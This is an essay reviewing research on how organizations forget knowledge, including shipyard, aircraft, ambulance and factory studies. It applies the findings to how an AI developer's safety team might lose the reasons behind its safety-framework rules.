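A plant that forgot as fast as the 1990 shipyards would need 72 percent more labour for its first planes after the strike, which is far more than a slight increase. The strikes are therefore strong evidence against such a rate in aircraft production, but much weaker evidence against Benkard's L-1011 estimate, which does imply a slight increase. That estimate also implies a slow recovery, with more than half of the extra labour still needed a year later. But the remaining gap would be only about 5 percent, which would be hard to see in a real plant's monthly costs, and any planes that managers finished during the strike would narrow it further.

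Costs also rose before the strikes, when nobody had yet stopped practising, so part of the increase may have come from bad relations between workers and management. Forgetting could then explain even less of the increase than Kleiner and colleagues suggest.

Their distinction between workers and the organization accounts for some of the disagreement. Benkard's λ includes the effect of workers getting rusty, so it would include a rise in costs that they set aside as individual forgetting. More importantly, strikers come back, usually to the jobs they left. A strike therefore shows what a few months without practice do to a workforce, but not what happens when a company lays people off and hires strangers two years later, or moves the remaining staff to unfamiliar jobs. Losses from departures and reassignments are the greater worry for an AI developer, because a safety researcher who resigns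 does not return three months later with the same memories.

### Late parts

A quick recovery from the strikes does not explain the later rise in L-1011 labour. Kleiner and colleagues proposed that late parts caused much of it. Their cost model included parts shortages, strikes and the removal of parts from unfinished planes. When an airliner in service breaks down, the airline may demand a replacement part at once, and the manufacturer takes it from a plane on the assembly line. Workers then have to wait for another part and fit it out of order.

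Parts shortages are a serious alternative explanation because they tend to occur at the same time as forgetting. After a slump, a manufacturer has little recent experience. Its suppliers have probably cut back too, so when orders recover, the suppliers cannot deliver fast enough, and workers spend hours waiting for parts or going back to unfinished jobs. Under either explanation, labour per plane would be high during a recovery. Late parts also fit the timing of the L-1011's peak in labour per plane, which came when output was high.

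The three economists had McDonnell Douglas's records of shortages for the MD-80. According to Clement, their model closely followed the plane's actual costs, including a period when costs rose as the company increased output to meet new orders. Forgetting was not needed to explain that rise. They had no such records from Lockheed for the L-1011, so they used a substitute variable. Including this variable reduced the apparent role of forgetting but did not eliminate it.

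The MD-80 result is the more convincing of the two. It shows that an aircraft plant's costs can rise during a recovery for reasons unrelated to memory, but it cannot show that this happened at Lockheed. A proxy for parts shortages that rises whenever orders recover would also pick up the effects of forgetting, since both follow a slump. The paper's abstract claims that the simpler explanations do at least as well as forgetting. That does not rule out forgetting, which its authors still call "important and interesting".

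Controlling for shortages can also remove real forgetting from the estimate. Suppose the purchasing staff who know which suppliers need early warning lose their jobs in a slump. When orders recover, their replacements order too late and the line runs short of parts. An analyst who controls for shortages will attribute the extra hours to late parts, although the parts were late because the company lost what its purchasing staff knew. Shortages could also result from real forgetting at a different firm, such as a supplier that laid off its machinists.

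### Engineers and a component factory

Two studies outside shipbuilding and aircraft production found no measurable loss of knowledge. One of them, *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* (Boone, Ganeshan and Hicks, 2008), used seven years of project data from an architectural engineering firm. The firm improved faster as it gained experience, and its knowledge showed virtually no depreciation.

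Of the measured settings, this one is closest to the work of a safety team. Professionals apply judgement to one project after another, and much of their output is written or drawn. It is reasonable to expect such a firm to forget less than a pizza store, if only because a new engineer can open an old project's files.

There are still reasons to be cautious about the figure. On logarithmic scales, forgetting flattens a learning curve, while accelerating improvement steepens it. A firm with both could leave records much like those of a firm with neither, especially if it had a steady supply of projects. Better design software would also steepen the curve over seven years, even if the firm's engineers learned nothing from their own projects. Omitted variables can hide forgetting as well as imitate it. Project data, like factory data, also measure how well the firm did its work, not whether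 its engineers remembered the reasons for their standards.

The most detailed result comes from Egelman, Epple and colleagues (2013). In *Learning by Doing in a Multi-Product Manufacturing Environment*, they studied an American company's plant in a developing country, where workers assembled and tested high-technology hardware components. They had about a decade of weekly shipment and staffing records, and spent 19 days at the plant watching the line and interviewing managers, engineers and trainers. Five generations of one main product made up 86 percent of output. The rest was fourteen other kinds of product, and customers' special requests brought the number of distinct variants to almost seven thousand.

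The estimated λ was 1.001 a week, with a standard error of 0.002. A value above 1 would mean that experience becomes more valuable with age, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 1. The lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval is about 0.997 a week, at which 86 percent of the stock would survive a year. The L-1011 rate is equivalent to about 0.991 a week and the shipyard rate to about 0.936, both well below the interval. The result held when Egelman and colleagues added a time trend to separate experience from general progress, and when they let knowledge pass more easily between some products than others.

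Argote and Epple, who helped write this paper, also wrote the 1990 shipyard study, and they used the same formula for the knowledge stock in both. The formula therefore does not always produce rapid forgetting, so the fast results are not purely an artefact of the method. The wartime data may still have been too poor for the method to work.

The factory also provides an example of omitted-variable bias. In a simple version of the equation, each doubling of experience appeared to bring a smaller benefit than the last. This slowdown disappeared once Egelman and colleagues included the number of customized variants for each unit shipped. The workers had kept learning at the same rate while handling more special orders, and a 1 percent increase in customization of the main product cut output by about 0.2 percent. Without records of the variants, the researchers would have wrongly concluded that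 learning was slowing. In another data set, the lack of such records could lead researchers to infer forgetting, because workers who apply the habits of one product to another make mistakes that look like lost knowledge.

The plant had several advantages that a shrinking firm would lack. Demand grew, and the company added workers as needed. It kept making old generations of its main product after introducing new ones, so the skills for making them remained in use. Engineers turned some of what they had learned into faster testing equipment and procedures. The estimate is good evidence that a growing factory can retain production knowledge for years, but weak evidence of how much the same factory would retain through a long slump.

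### How far the fast estimates survive

Benkard anticipated several of these objections, including the strike, which ended more than two years before L-1011 labour peaked. Kleiner and colleagues' work otherwise supports the sceptics, but their finding that costs quickly return to normal after a strike supports Benkard here, because such a brief effect cannot explain hours that rose for years. If forgetting did not cause the long rise, late parts must explain most of it.

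The aircraft study did not measure late parts. It did find that the cost of changing the production rate does not explain the rise, which is some evidence against shortages as the cause, since they are most likely when a plant speeds up. But a shortage can last for months after the production rate has settled, and a variable that depends only on changes in the rate would not capture it.

Benkard used outside influences such as world GDP to correct for the effect of high costs on sales. The correction works only if those influences affect labour per plane solely through Lockheed's production. But when world GDP growth increases air travel, all aircraft manufacturers get more orders and compete for the same engines, forgings and electronics. The resulting parts shortages could raise Lockheed's labour per plane, and the correction would not remove that effect.

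The small standard error on the L-1011 estimate does not settle the matter either. It measures how far λ might be off by chance if the equation contains everything it should, and the critics argue that it does not. They have shown that the published rate could be too high, but they cannot say by how much without Lockheed's own records of shortages. Whether or not it is too high, they also need something besides Wright's formula to explain why L-1011 labour rose.

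The shipyard estimate is less reliable still. Argote, Beckman and Epple measured a yard's physical capital only by its number of shipways, and Thompson's records show how much else was changing. Their time trend could account for improvements that all the yards shared, but not for changes at a single yard, such as the arrival of new cranes. Thompson's better records for the same yards give a much lower rate, so his estimate deserves more weight, and the earlier figure of 25 percent a month is not a sound general guide to how fast organizations forget.

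This evidence does not show that the rate of forgetting is zero in every organization. In 2013 Egelman and colleagues listed six studies, besides the 1990 study, that had found significant depreciation, and two that had found little or none. Adding their own paper, the engineering firm and the work on strikes makes the count more even, but the settings differ too much to draw a conclusion from a count. The strikers returned to work and the component factory was growing, while Lockheed had years of low orders and an unusual rule that moved its remaining workers from job to job. All of these results could be accurate if firms keep most of what they know while people stay and the work continues, and lose it faster when people leave or the work stops.

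## The case that some forgetting is deliberate and useful

Workers learn some things they would do better to forget, such as the wartime welders' habit of filling joints with loose metal, but the production studies treat any loss of experience as harmful. Some management researchers therefore ask what an organization lost, and whether anyone meant to lose it, before they call the loss a failure. They argue that firms should do more of certain kinds of forgetting. Whether they are right matters to an AI developer that revises its safety framework every year or so, because each revision is a chance to drop something.

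### Four kinds of forgetting

In *Remembrance of things past?* (2004), de Holan and Phillips proposed a theory of how and why organizations forget. *Managing Organizational Forgetting*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article for managers, presents the theory as four kinds of forgetting, based on whether the organization lost the knowledge by accident or on purpose and whether that knowledge was already established there or new.

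| | Established knowledge | New knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental | Memory decay | Failure to capture |
| Purposeful | Unlearning | Avoiding bad habits |

Memory decay is the loss of something the organization used to know. Failure to capture happens earlier, when somebody learns something useful but nobody else adopts it, so it disappears when that person moves on. Unlearning, in this scheme, means getting rid of established knowledge that does harm, though many writers use the word for any deliberate forgetting. Avoiding bad habits means stopping a harmful new practice before it takes hold. The article in MIT Sloan Management Review mentions habits a company picks up from a partner.

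It can be hard to tell whether an organization meant to forget. Fernandez and Sune (2009), in *Organizational forgetting and its causes*, studied two cases in higher education. According to Lee (2024), in *Tolerated Organizational Forgetting in the U.S. Air Force*, they looked for two signs of intention: the organization could control what it kept, and it decided consciously through a clear process. By that standard, a department that drops a practice because nobody mentioned it to the new head has forgotten by accident, even if the new head welcomes the change.

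After interviewing 26 civilian employees from eight Air Force organizations, Lee argued that some forgetting is "tolerated" rather than accidental or purposeful. The organization has policies and means for keeping knowledge but lets it go anyway, because other tasks come first, nobody has to answer for the loss, and leaders concentrate on the near term. This could easily happen at an AI developer. Managers may know that the person who drafted a rule is leaving and has never written down the reasons, but put off asking because a model is due for release that week.

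### The Cuban hotels

The theory rests on an exploratory study of learning in international business alliances. De Holan, who also publishes as Martin de Holan, had written a doctoral thesis on such alliances in Cuba, and the 2004 paper almost certainly draws on that fieldwork. After the fall of the Soviet Union, the Cuban government brought in foreign hotel chains to raise local hotels to international standards. *The dynamics of knowledge in international strategic alliances* (Martin de Holan, 2000) studied seven hotels wholly or partly owned by one Cuban conglomerate. Six had a foreign partner, and the seventh, included for comparison, did not. The hotels worked under similar constraints, yet some did much better than others.

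The research began with one successful hotel and then extended to the rest. It included 78 interviews, mostly with managers, that averaged 63 minutes. The researchers checked in as ordinary guests and refused special privileges. They also returned to each hotel over more than two years and compared new accounts with earlier ones. This could reveal forgetting that a single interview would miss, because people cannot report what they no longer remember.

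The younger hotels were mostly trying to acquire and develop knowledge, while the older ones were trying not to lose it. Martin de Holan called the effort to keep knowledge in the organization "consolidation". Retention took work, which fits Benkard's suggestion that a firm might be able to raise its retention rate by spending money on it.

These invented examples show how each of the four kinds might look in a hotel like these. The front desk learns to check in a coachload of tourists in ten minutes, then forgets how over a quiet summer (memory decay). A visiting chef teaches one cook to plan a buffet with less waste, and the cook never shows anyone else (failure to capture). Staff who worked in the building before its renovation still close breakfast at nine because it suited the kitchen, and the new manager gets them to stop (unlearning). The foreign partner routinely overbooks its rooms,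 and the hotel decides not to copy the practice (avoiding bad habits).

Seven hotels are enough to suggest that different kinds of forgetting exist and how they come about, but not to show how common each kind is or how fast it happens. The fieldwork has no measure equivalent to a retention rate. The thesis examines how hotels gain and pass on knowledge, so it studied young alliances, where learning was likely to be at its peak. A study of forgetting would have included more old organizations, which have more knowledge to lose.

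### In praise of forgetting

*In Praise of Organizational Forgetting* (Easterby-Smith and Lyles, 2011) argues that forgetting, though it does harm, has benefits that most writers overlook. Organizations often keep systems that no longer serve their purpose, and a willingness to forget makes these easier to give up. It also helps people question the values and principles behind a routine, which is harder than correcting departures from the routine. A unit that takes over a practice from elsewhere can adapt it more freely if nobody insists on the original. A company that works too hard at preserving what its senior staff know may neglect newcomers' ideas.

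Forgetting can also protect morale. One example is Churchill, who in 1940 turned public attention from the British army's defeat in France to the successful evacuation from Dunkirk. An organization may likewise need to stop dwelling on a failure before its staff can believe in the next project.

Forgetting can also be convenient for senior managers. Large organizations often move them between posts, and those who move are no longer responsible for mistakes made in the old job. Major errors then go unmentioned because no senior person gains from a full account of them. This is a serious objection to deliberate forgetting on a safety team, since an embarrassing mistake is often the best reason for a rule.

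Easterby-Smith and Lyles use "unlearning" for deliberate attempts to discard knowledge, and they study forgetting, which need not be planned. But they also suggest that managers can encourage forgetting through training that challenges old practices and by rotating staff regularly. Rotation works because memory depends on its setting, and people who leave the place where something happened have fewer reminders of it. However, managers cannot choose what people will forget. Rotation may make people less attached to a bad procedure, but it may equally make them forget why a good one exists.

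The paper lists "the reasons for establishing particular systems and routines" among the things an organization may forget. It later describes the forgetting of routines as losing either the original rationale or the routine itself, but says little about how the effects differ. Losing an outdated routine frees a firm from it, but when only the rationale is lost, people keep following the routine without the best means of telling whether it is outdated. The benefits that the paper claims for shedding old practices come from losing the routine.

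### How well researchers have tested the categories

Mariano, Casey and Olivera (2020), in *Organizational forgetting Part I*, systematically reviewed the literature and found it fragmented across fields and methods. They sorted it into two modes, accidental and purposeful, which correspond to de Holan and Phillips's first question. They also found three main subjects: knowledge depreciation, knowledge loss and unlearning. None of these is defined by whether the lost knowledge was established or new, so de Holan and Phillips's second question seems to have attracted less research.

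Only the depreciation studies, including those of ships and aircraft, produce rates, and their λ does not separate the four kinds of forgetting. It could fall because a riveter leaves without passing on a better method (failure to capture), because a crew gets rusty (memory decay) or because a dangerous shortcut is banned (unlearning).

Researchers disagree about whether unlearning is a useful concept. Its supporters often cite Bo Hedberg, who argued in 1981 that organizations have to discard old knowledge before they can learn. Howells and Scholderer (2016), in *Forget unlearning*, examined the psychology research that Hedberg supposedly drew on and found that it did not support his claim. Tsang (2017), in *How the concept of organizational unlearning contributes to studies of learning organizations*, responded to their charge that the concept is superfluous. A 2024 review, *Organizational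 unlearning as a process*, describes the concept's foundations, and even its reason for existing, as still under debate. According to *Investigating unlearning and forgetting in organizations*, studies have linked unlearning to benefits such as innovation, but many of the other effects that its supporters propose remain unstudied.

The psychological dispute matters less for a safety framework than for a factory, because a developer that deletes a provision is no longer bound by it, whatever its staff remember. Dropping a rule is safest when the developer remembers exactly why it was there, in case the danger returns, so what researchers call purposeful forgetting may work best without any loss of memory.

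Lee's more practical objection is that unlearning assumes organizations can tell which knowledge they will not need. Lee doubts that many can, because their future demands are uncertain and they often do not know what they already know. Managers may also have interests of their own. Mariano, Casey and Olivera (2018), in *Managers and organizational forgetting*, found that managers helped to break up old beliefs but also preserved existing knowledge and power structures.

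### One provision, forgotten four ways

Suppose an AI developer's safety framework requires the company to wait fourteen days between finishing a model's biological-weapons tests and deciding whether to release it. The rule and everything that follows about it are invented.

None of the following background is in the published text. The company uses software to grade the model's answers, and the grader once passed a dangerous answer as harmless. Because of this, the drafters wanted two outside biologists to check a sample of answers by hand before each release. They considered a seven-day wait but rejected it because the biologists have other jobs. They also assumed that no automated grader would match a specialist for some time.

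Memory decay could leave a company complying with the rule but without its protection. For two years the release team knows the reason, because the drafters explained it and put a memo in the team's folder. Then the company reorganizes, the folder goes into an archive, and the new team assumes the two weeks are for preparing the announcement. It still waits fourteen days but no longer sends anything to the biologists.

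The surviving memo may not help much. Easterby-Smith and Lyles describe a storage room at the glassmaker Pilkington where each box of old records had a barcode showing who had deposited it, but nothing recorded its contents. To find anything, a searcher had to know what the depositor had worked on, and the depositor might have left or died.

Failure to capture is the loss of newer knowledge. During the third wait, one of the biologists notices that the grader tends to miss dangerous instructions when the model spreads them over several messages. The biologist tells the engineer on duty, who corrects that one result and tells nobody else. At the next release, the grader makes the same mistake.

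The reason for the rule could disappear in the same way if the two drafters settled it in conversation and never wrote it down, perhaps because they were busy or did not want to put the grader's failure on record. Only they would then know why the wait exists. Several years later, the loss would look like memory decay because the rule would be old. Colleagues searching the archive for a memo would not find one, and they could not tell whether it had been lost or never written. They could learn the reason only from one of the drafters, who might work for a competitor by then and might no longer remember.

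In the unlearning case, automated graders improve. The team compares the latest grader with the biologists on several thousand answers, including those that fooled earlier versions, and finds that it catches everything the biologists do. Because the assumption behind the rule no longer holds, the company deletes the rule, publishes the comparison and releases its models two weeks sooner.

The developer might need to avoid a bad habit when it starts working with a partner that announces release dates before finishing its tests. If the developer did the same, the biologists would be reporting to people who had already promised customers a date. The release team refuses to announce early, but it sees the problem only because it knows that the biologists' findings are supposed to be able to stop a release. A team that thought the fortnight was for publicity would see no harm in announcing early.

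### Dropping a rule without knowing its reason

In the two purposeful cases, the people who made the decision knew what the wait was for. Suppose instead that the reason has already decayed when a new head of releases asks what the fortnight's wait achieves, and nobody can say. The managers discuss the rule, vote and delete it. They have the authority and follow a clear process, so the deletion meets both of Fernandez and Sune's conditions for purposeful forgetting. But they mean to remove only a delay, and they accidentally also remove the company's promise of time for an outside check on its grader.

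The managers could judge the rule by its results instead of by the drafters' reasons. This works for rules that deal with frequent problems but works badly for rules that deal with rare and serious ones, which are the main concern of a safety framework. Suppose the biologists would find a dangerous error in one release out of fifty. The chance that they find nothing in twenty releases is 0.98^20, or about 67 percent, so the rule would probably look useless by then even if it were working perfectly. And if an earlier team had already stopped sending answers to the biologists, the wait could not have caught anything, and the managers would have the lack of findings as evidence for dropping the wait too.

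Companies still have good reasons to drop old provisions. An obsolete waiting period delays every release, including one that fixes a weakness in the previous model, and takes up the time of specialists who could be looking at newer dangers. Staff who must follow one pointless rule may take the others less seriously. AI also changes so fast that an assumption about what graders can do might hold for only a year or two. If a company refused to delete any rule until someone produced the original reason, it could never remove a rule whose reason nobody had recorded, and its framework would fill up with requirements that nobody understood.

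The drafters may also have been wrong, or may defend their rule long after it has stopped being useful. Easterby-Smith and Lyles are persuasive here, because newcomers with no stake in a decision are often better placed to question it. But newcomers can read the drafters' memo and still disagree with it. They help because they are not attached to the rule, and they can learn its purpose without becoming attached.

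The more harm deleting an unexplained provision could cause, the more a developer should do to understand it first. A company can drop a rule that only sets the format of a report and see whether anyone complains. But if the rule could prevent the release of a dangerous model, the company should first try to contact the people who wrote it and work out which dangers it might have addressed. The drafters could have spared their successors most of this work by adding a sentence to the framework promising to end the wait once an automated grader catches everything that two biologists do.

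## Whether departures cause the loss

The first researchers to test the obvious explanation for organizational forgetting, staff turnover, found no support for it, although several of the fastest estimates come from businesses that people leave often. In the 1990 shipyard study, Argote, Beckman and Epple added each yard's hiring and separation rates (how many workers joined and left, relative to its workforce) to their equation. If departures had caused the forgetting, these rates should have explained part of the loss, and λ should have risen towards 1. Neither rate had a significant effect on output, and λ stayed near 0.70 a month.

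They thought this was because most jobs in the yards were standardized and needed little skill, so a replacement could soon do what the previous worker had done. They suspected that turnover would do more harm where work was more skilled and less standardized, which describes most of a safety team's work.

The pizza researchers suspected that high turnover caused their stores' forgetting, but López and Suñé note in *Turnover-induced Forgetting* that the researchers could not confirm this. Thompson re-examined turnover in the shipyards with better records, and David and Brachet describe the evidence from the two shipyard studies as mixed.

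Thompson's low overall rate of forgetting may be better evidence that departures caused little loss than any test of the turnover rates. Workers came and went throughout the war, so if a shipyard lost little or nothing of what it knew, the people who left cannot have taken much with them. The argument is weaker if yards forgot faster than that, and David and Brachet cite Thompson's paper for a figure of only about 35 percent of the stock of knowledge surviving a year.

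### What turnover rates leave out

A separation rate counts the people who leave but doesn't measure what they know. David and Brachet describe two identical ambulance companies, one replacing a highly experienced paramedic and the other a relative beginner. Both have the same turnover, but the first loses far more experience. The separation rate is an adequate proxy for lost experience only in special cases, such as when the number of leavers perfectly predicts that loss.

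The usual measure of knowledge stock can't detect the effect of departures either, because it counts the experience of people who have left the same as everyone else's. To detect that effect, a researcher needs to know who did each job and when that person left.

### Tracking individual paramedics

Ambulance records contain this information. David and Brachet used those of companies in Mississippi from 1991 to 2005, counting each paramedic's runs to people injured in car crashes, falls, assaults and similar incidents. Their equation divides a company's experience, E, into the contributions of stayers, leavers and newcomers:

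E = (λS + s) + γG + μn

Here S is the experience that the current staff had built up by the previous quarter, and s is the number of runs they have made since. G is the remaining experience of people who have left, and n is the number of runs by newcomers in their first quarter. λ is the share of the current staff's experience that survives a quarter, and γ is the same share for people who have left. This γ is unrelated to the exponent γ in the shipyard equation. μ is the value of a newcomer's run relative to a run by an established colleague.

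Earlier researchers had only company totals, so in effect they assumed that γ equals λ and that μ equals 1, which reduces the equation to the ordinary knowledge-stock formula. If the experience of people who leave does fade faster, fitting that formula to company totals gives a single retention rate between λ and γ, and researchers cannot tell from the totals how much each contributed.

David and Brachet measured performance by the time from a crew's alert to the patient's arrival at hospital, which averaged 36 minutes. Experienced paramedics know faster routes, choose treatments more quickly and need less outside advice. Dispatchers send whichever ambulance is near and available, so veterans do not get the easier patients. David and Brachet also tried their method on the time between the emergency call and the crew's alert, which paramedics cannot influence, and found that experience had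 no effect on it, as expected.

David and Brachet built the paramedics' work histories from about 613,000 runs. They based their estimates on 139,651 runs between 2001 and 2005, the years for which the state had detailed treatment records. They compared runs within the same contract area because a rural ambulance has farther to drive, however good its crew is.

They estimated λ at 0.771 a quarter and γ at 0.369. The table shows what these rates imply over longer periods, along with the single rate of 0.699 from company totals.

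| Whose experience | Left after 3 months | After 6 months | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who stay | 77% | 59% | 35% |
| People who have left | 37% | 14% | 2% |
| Company totals | 70% | 49% | 24% |

Some of the leavers' experience stays with the company for a while, perhaps because colleagues have picked up their methods. But half of it is lost in about two months, compared with eight months for the experience of people who stay. The estimate of μ was 1.34 with a standard error of 1.67, which is too imprecise to tell whether a newcomer's runs are worth more or less than a colleague's.

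David and Brachet repeated the older test by adding hiring and separation rates to the equation for company totals. When they compared different areas, both rates appeared to slow the ambulances down. Within areas the effect disappeared, possibly because small rural companies have both high turnover and long drives. The retention rate was 0.699 with or without the hiring and separation rates in the equation. This is close to the shipyard result, yet in Mississippi the experience of leavers clearly faded faster. The 1990 finding is therefore weak evidence that departures did no harm in the shipyards, since the test can miss a real effect.

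### How much of a company's loss comes from departures

David and Brachet conclude that turnover causes about twice as much loss of experience as skill decay. Skill decay is the share of experience that a paramedic who stays in the job loses in a quarter, which is 0.229 (1 − 0.771). The effect of turnover is the additional loss when a paramedic leaves, which is 0.402 (0.771 − 0.369).

Across the five sets of control variables, the ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.1 in comparisons of runs within areas, but never exceeds 1 in comparisons across areas. The within-area comparisons are more believable because they account for distance, but "twice" is near the top of their range. The direction of the effect is better supported, since leavers' experience fades faster in all ten versions of the equation.

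The paper also attributes 62 percent of organizational forgetting to turnover. That figure applies to a single job in which a complete beginner replaces a paramedic with average experience. It is not turnover's share of a whole company's loss, because most paramedics stay from one quarter to the next and their skills decay too.

Suppose a company's paramedics have 2,000 runs' worth of experience between them, and that those who leave hold 500 of the 2,000. After three months, the company retains about 1,157 of the 1,500 held by those who stayed and about 185 of the 500 held by those who left, a loss of 659. It would have lost 458 if everyone had stayed, so departures account for the other 201, or 30 percent of the loss, even with extraordinarily high turnover.

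The estimates for the real companies support the same conclusion. If leavers' experience had lasted as long as everyone else's, the companies would have lost about 23 percent of their stock of experience each quarter. They lost about 30 percent, so departures caused roughly a quarter of the forgetting, and people getting rusty caused the rest. But a safety team is much smaller than most ambulance companies, and one resignation could easily remove a quarter or more of its experience.

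Lost experience had only a modest effect on the paramedics' work. David and Brachet estimate that a paramedic with 50 percent more experience completed a run about 40 seconds faster. They also caution against applying their results to work that people produce jointly, since they could credit each run to a particular crew. Nobody can credit parts of a safety framework to particular drafters in the same way, because the drafters argue over a threshold until they agree, and what one of them knows may make sense only alongside what the others know.

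### New workers at a car plant

At one car plant, newcomers did as well as experienced workers almost immediately. *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2012) covers a year of production at the plant, nearly 200,000 cars, just after it had redesigned both its car and its production process. Computers recorded defects at several hundred points on the line. Average defects per car fell from about 70 to about 20 in the first eight weeks, and to near 10 by the end of the year.

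Seven weeks after production began, the plant started a second shift with new workers, who had spent a week watching the first shift at work. The second shift had fewer defects than the first from the outset, and averaged 5 to 10 percent fewer over the year. If the improvement had existed only in the knowledge and skills of the first shift's workers, the second shift should have started near the original 70 defects. Epple, Argote and Murphy (1996) had studied the same question at a plant that added a second shift, in *An Empirical Investigation of the Microstructure of Knowledge Acquisition and Transfer*, and Levitt and colleagues describe the finding as similar to their own.

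Much of what the plant had learned therefore seems to have been in its tools, layout and procedures. Workers wrote problems on their team's whiteboard, and about every two weeks managers came to deal with those they could fix at reasonable cost. Once a manager had fixed a badly placed tool, the next worker benefited without hearing of the problem. Such fixes preserve performance efficiently but don't record why each change was made.

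Levitt and colleagues also used absences to test whether knowledge belonged to individual workers. If it did, defects should have risen sharply on days when many workers were absent. Across 3,293 combinations of department, shift and day, doubling the number of absences was associated with about 11 percent more defects. If absences had stayed at the low end of their usual range (the 25th percentile) all year, average defects would have been only about 1 percent lower.

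The plant still appeared to lose knowledge. In the weekly data the estimated retention rate was 0.965, at which about 20 percent of the stock of knowledge would survive a 45-week production year, and the daily data implied an even faster loss. But allowing for forgetting barely improved the fit, and the weekly estimate is also compatible with no forgetting. If knowledge did fade, it could have faded for reasons unrelated to who was at work, which would be consistent with the small effect of absences.

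Changing the product did more damage than changing the workers. When the plant introduced a second version of the car, defects on that version started high, even though both shifts were experienced by then. Starting a third version raised defects on the first by almost 30 percent, perhaps because it distracted people who would otherwise have been solving the first version's problems. Keeping the same staff does not protect an organization when its task changes, as a safety team's task does when a new kind of model arrives.

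Neither test in the car plant involved losing people for good. Absent workers come back, and the second shift joined a plant where the first shift was still working. The first shift's defects also rose by about 15 percent while the second was starting up, which Levitt and colleagues suggest may be because the plant diverted resources to the new shift. The newcomers learned quickly, but they had spent a week watching people who understood the process, which recruits cannot do at a company whose experts have already resigned.

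### Procedures and coordination

The evidence from the car plant supports Argote, Beckman and Epple's explanation for the shipyards, that standardized work protects a firm from turnover. Ton and Huckman tested a version of this idea in *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance*, using four years of store records from a large American retail chain. On average, stores with higher turnover had lower profit margins and worse customer service. The harm was concentrated in stores where managers were lax about the company's standard procedures, and higher turnover did not reduce performance where managers enforced them closely.

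All the stores belonged to one company with written procedures, so they differed in how closely staff followed them. An AI developer with a detailed safety framework could likewise follow it closely or loosely. Close enforcement would keep a safety team running its tests after the framework's drafters had left, but it would not preserve their reasons.

Workers in simple, standardized jobs can still be hard to replace when the work depends on people who are used to working together. In *Manufacturing productivity with worker turnover*, Moon, Bergemann and colleagues (2023) used staffing, pay and production data from the supply chain of a major consumer electronics manufacturer, where workers repeat known tasks on production lines. Turnover hurt production by making the work harder to coordinate. Moon and colleagues calculated that raising wages to keep more workers could cut variable production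 costs, including wages, by up to 21 percent, or $594 million for the product they studied. Part of this saving comes from needing less overtime and fewer spare workers, so it doesn't measure how much the firm forgot.

Conversely, skilled workers can leave often with little harm to the firm. Leunig (2003), in *Piece rates and learning*, found that ring spinners in New England's textile mills improved substantially on the job around 1905, yet high turnover reduced the industry's labour productivity only slightly. The mills could vary how much machinery each worker used, so beginners presumably started with less and faster workers ran the rest. A safety team can similarly give recruits fewer or easier tests to run. But it can't lighten the work in this way when the company must decide this month whether a threshold still makes sense and the people who set it have gone.

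### Which people leave, and why

An overall turnover rate also combines departures that do very different amounts of harm. Argote, Epple, Rao and Murphy (1997), in *The Acquisition and Depreciation of Knowledge in a Manufacturing Organization*, separated departures at a truck plant by cause. Productivity suffered when workers left the production line because they had been promoted for good performance, but other kinds of departure had no significant effect.

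The plant lost know-how even though the promoted workers stayed with the company, as happened with Lockheed's reassignments. On a safety team, colleagues could still ask a promoted researcher about an old decision if they knew whom to ask.

Research on other industries also separates people who resign from people who are dismissed. *Quits Versus Discharges Across Job Levels* (Simón, Avgerinos and Revilla, 2023) studied a retailer operating in 39 countries. Dismissals of both managers and ordinary staff improved performance, though to different degrees. The effect of staff resignations depended on how many there were. A 2013 meta-analysis by Park and Shaw, summarized in The Psychologist, found that higher overall turnover put performance at risk, but it found no clear relationship between dismissals and performance. The benefit of losing poor performers may roughly cancel the cost of replacing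 them.

These findings are about how well a firm performs, so they could mislead a safety team that wants to preserve its reasoning. A drafter who loses their job for missing deadlines, or in a reorganization unrelated to performance, may be the only person who remembers why a rule exists.

### Sudden changes of staff

All the retention rates so far are based on the assumption that a firm loses the same share of its knowledge in every period. López and Suñé (2013), in *Turnover-induced Forgetting and its Impact on Productivity*, found instead that forgetting occurred only in episodes of abrupt staff change, so productivity could fall even as cumulative output kept growing.

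López and Suñé's *Turnover-induced Forgetting* examines a factory line where workers cut salted cod with a mechanical saw. They recorded who worked on each of 225 shifts between April 2005 and May 2006. The line's equipment and layout stayed the same throughout, and its supervisors hardly changed. This rules out several of the factors whose omission makes the shipyard and aircraft estimates doubtful.

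At first about three permanent workers ran the line, at more than 120 percent of the company's standard rate. When demand rose, the company expanded the crew to between six and ten, partly with temporary workers who had never done the job and were nervous of the blade. Efficiency fell to about 80 percent, and it dropped again each time another beginner joined. The line beat the standard rate again when the company returned to a smaller, experienced crew. That crew was still larger than the original one, so crew size was not the problem.

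López and Suñé count this as forgetting because they define an organization's knowledge as the average experience of the people at work. By that definition, a firm forgets when it hires a beginner, even if everyone else stays and remembers everything. Suppose three veterans keep working at 120 percent of the standard rate and five beginners join them at 56 percent. The line's average is then 80 percent, as it was in the factory, although nobody has forgotten how to cut fish. López and Suñé attribute the fall to dilution by new workers rather than to experts leaving with their knowledge. Efficiency recovered when the beginners left, so some departures improved it.

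Dilution matters to a fast-growing company, although it differs from organizational forgetting as measured in the shipyard and ambulance studies. If five people know why a safety provision exists and the team grows from ten to fifty, the share who know falls from half to a tenth even if nobody leaves. The knowledge still exists, but a meeting about the provision is much less likely to include someone who has it.

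The timing of the loss matters whether the cause is hiring or departures. Imagine a team that loses nothing for eleven months and then half of its knowledge in the twelfth, when several people resign together. Its average monthly retention rate is 0.944. At that steady rate, it would have lost almost 30 percent by the middle of the year, but it had actually lost nothing by then. A smooth rate can be correct on average over many teams and still be of little use for predicting when any one of them will forget.

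### When departures are costly

Departures matter most when the people who leave know something that the organization has not built into its equipment or procedures, and when they go before others have learned it from them. The ambulance companies were vulnerable because paramedics take their judgement and knowledge of the roads with them when they leave. The car plant was much less vulnerable because managers kept turning what workers noticed into changes on the line, and the second shift could learn from the first. These two conditions fit the evidence better than skill alone does. The mills easily absorbed the departures of skilled New England spinners, whereas departures of electronics workers were expensive even though their tasks were simple.

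So the 1990 guess about skilled, unstandardized work is plausible but incomplete. No study here compares high-skill and low-skill jobs within one organization while tracking what each departing worker knew. The ambulance study comes closest to measuring the loss person by person, and it found that forgetting by people who stayed did more harm to the companies as a whole than departures did. Keeping every member of a safety team would therefore not be enough to preserve the reasoning behind its rules if nobody discussed it for years.

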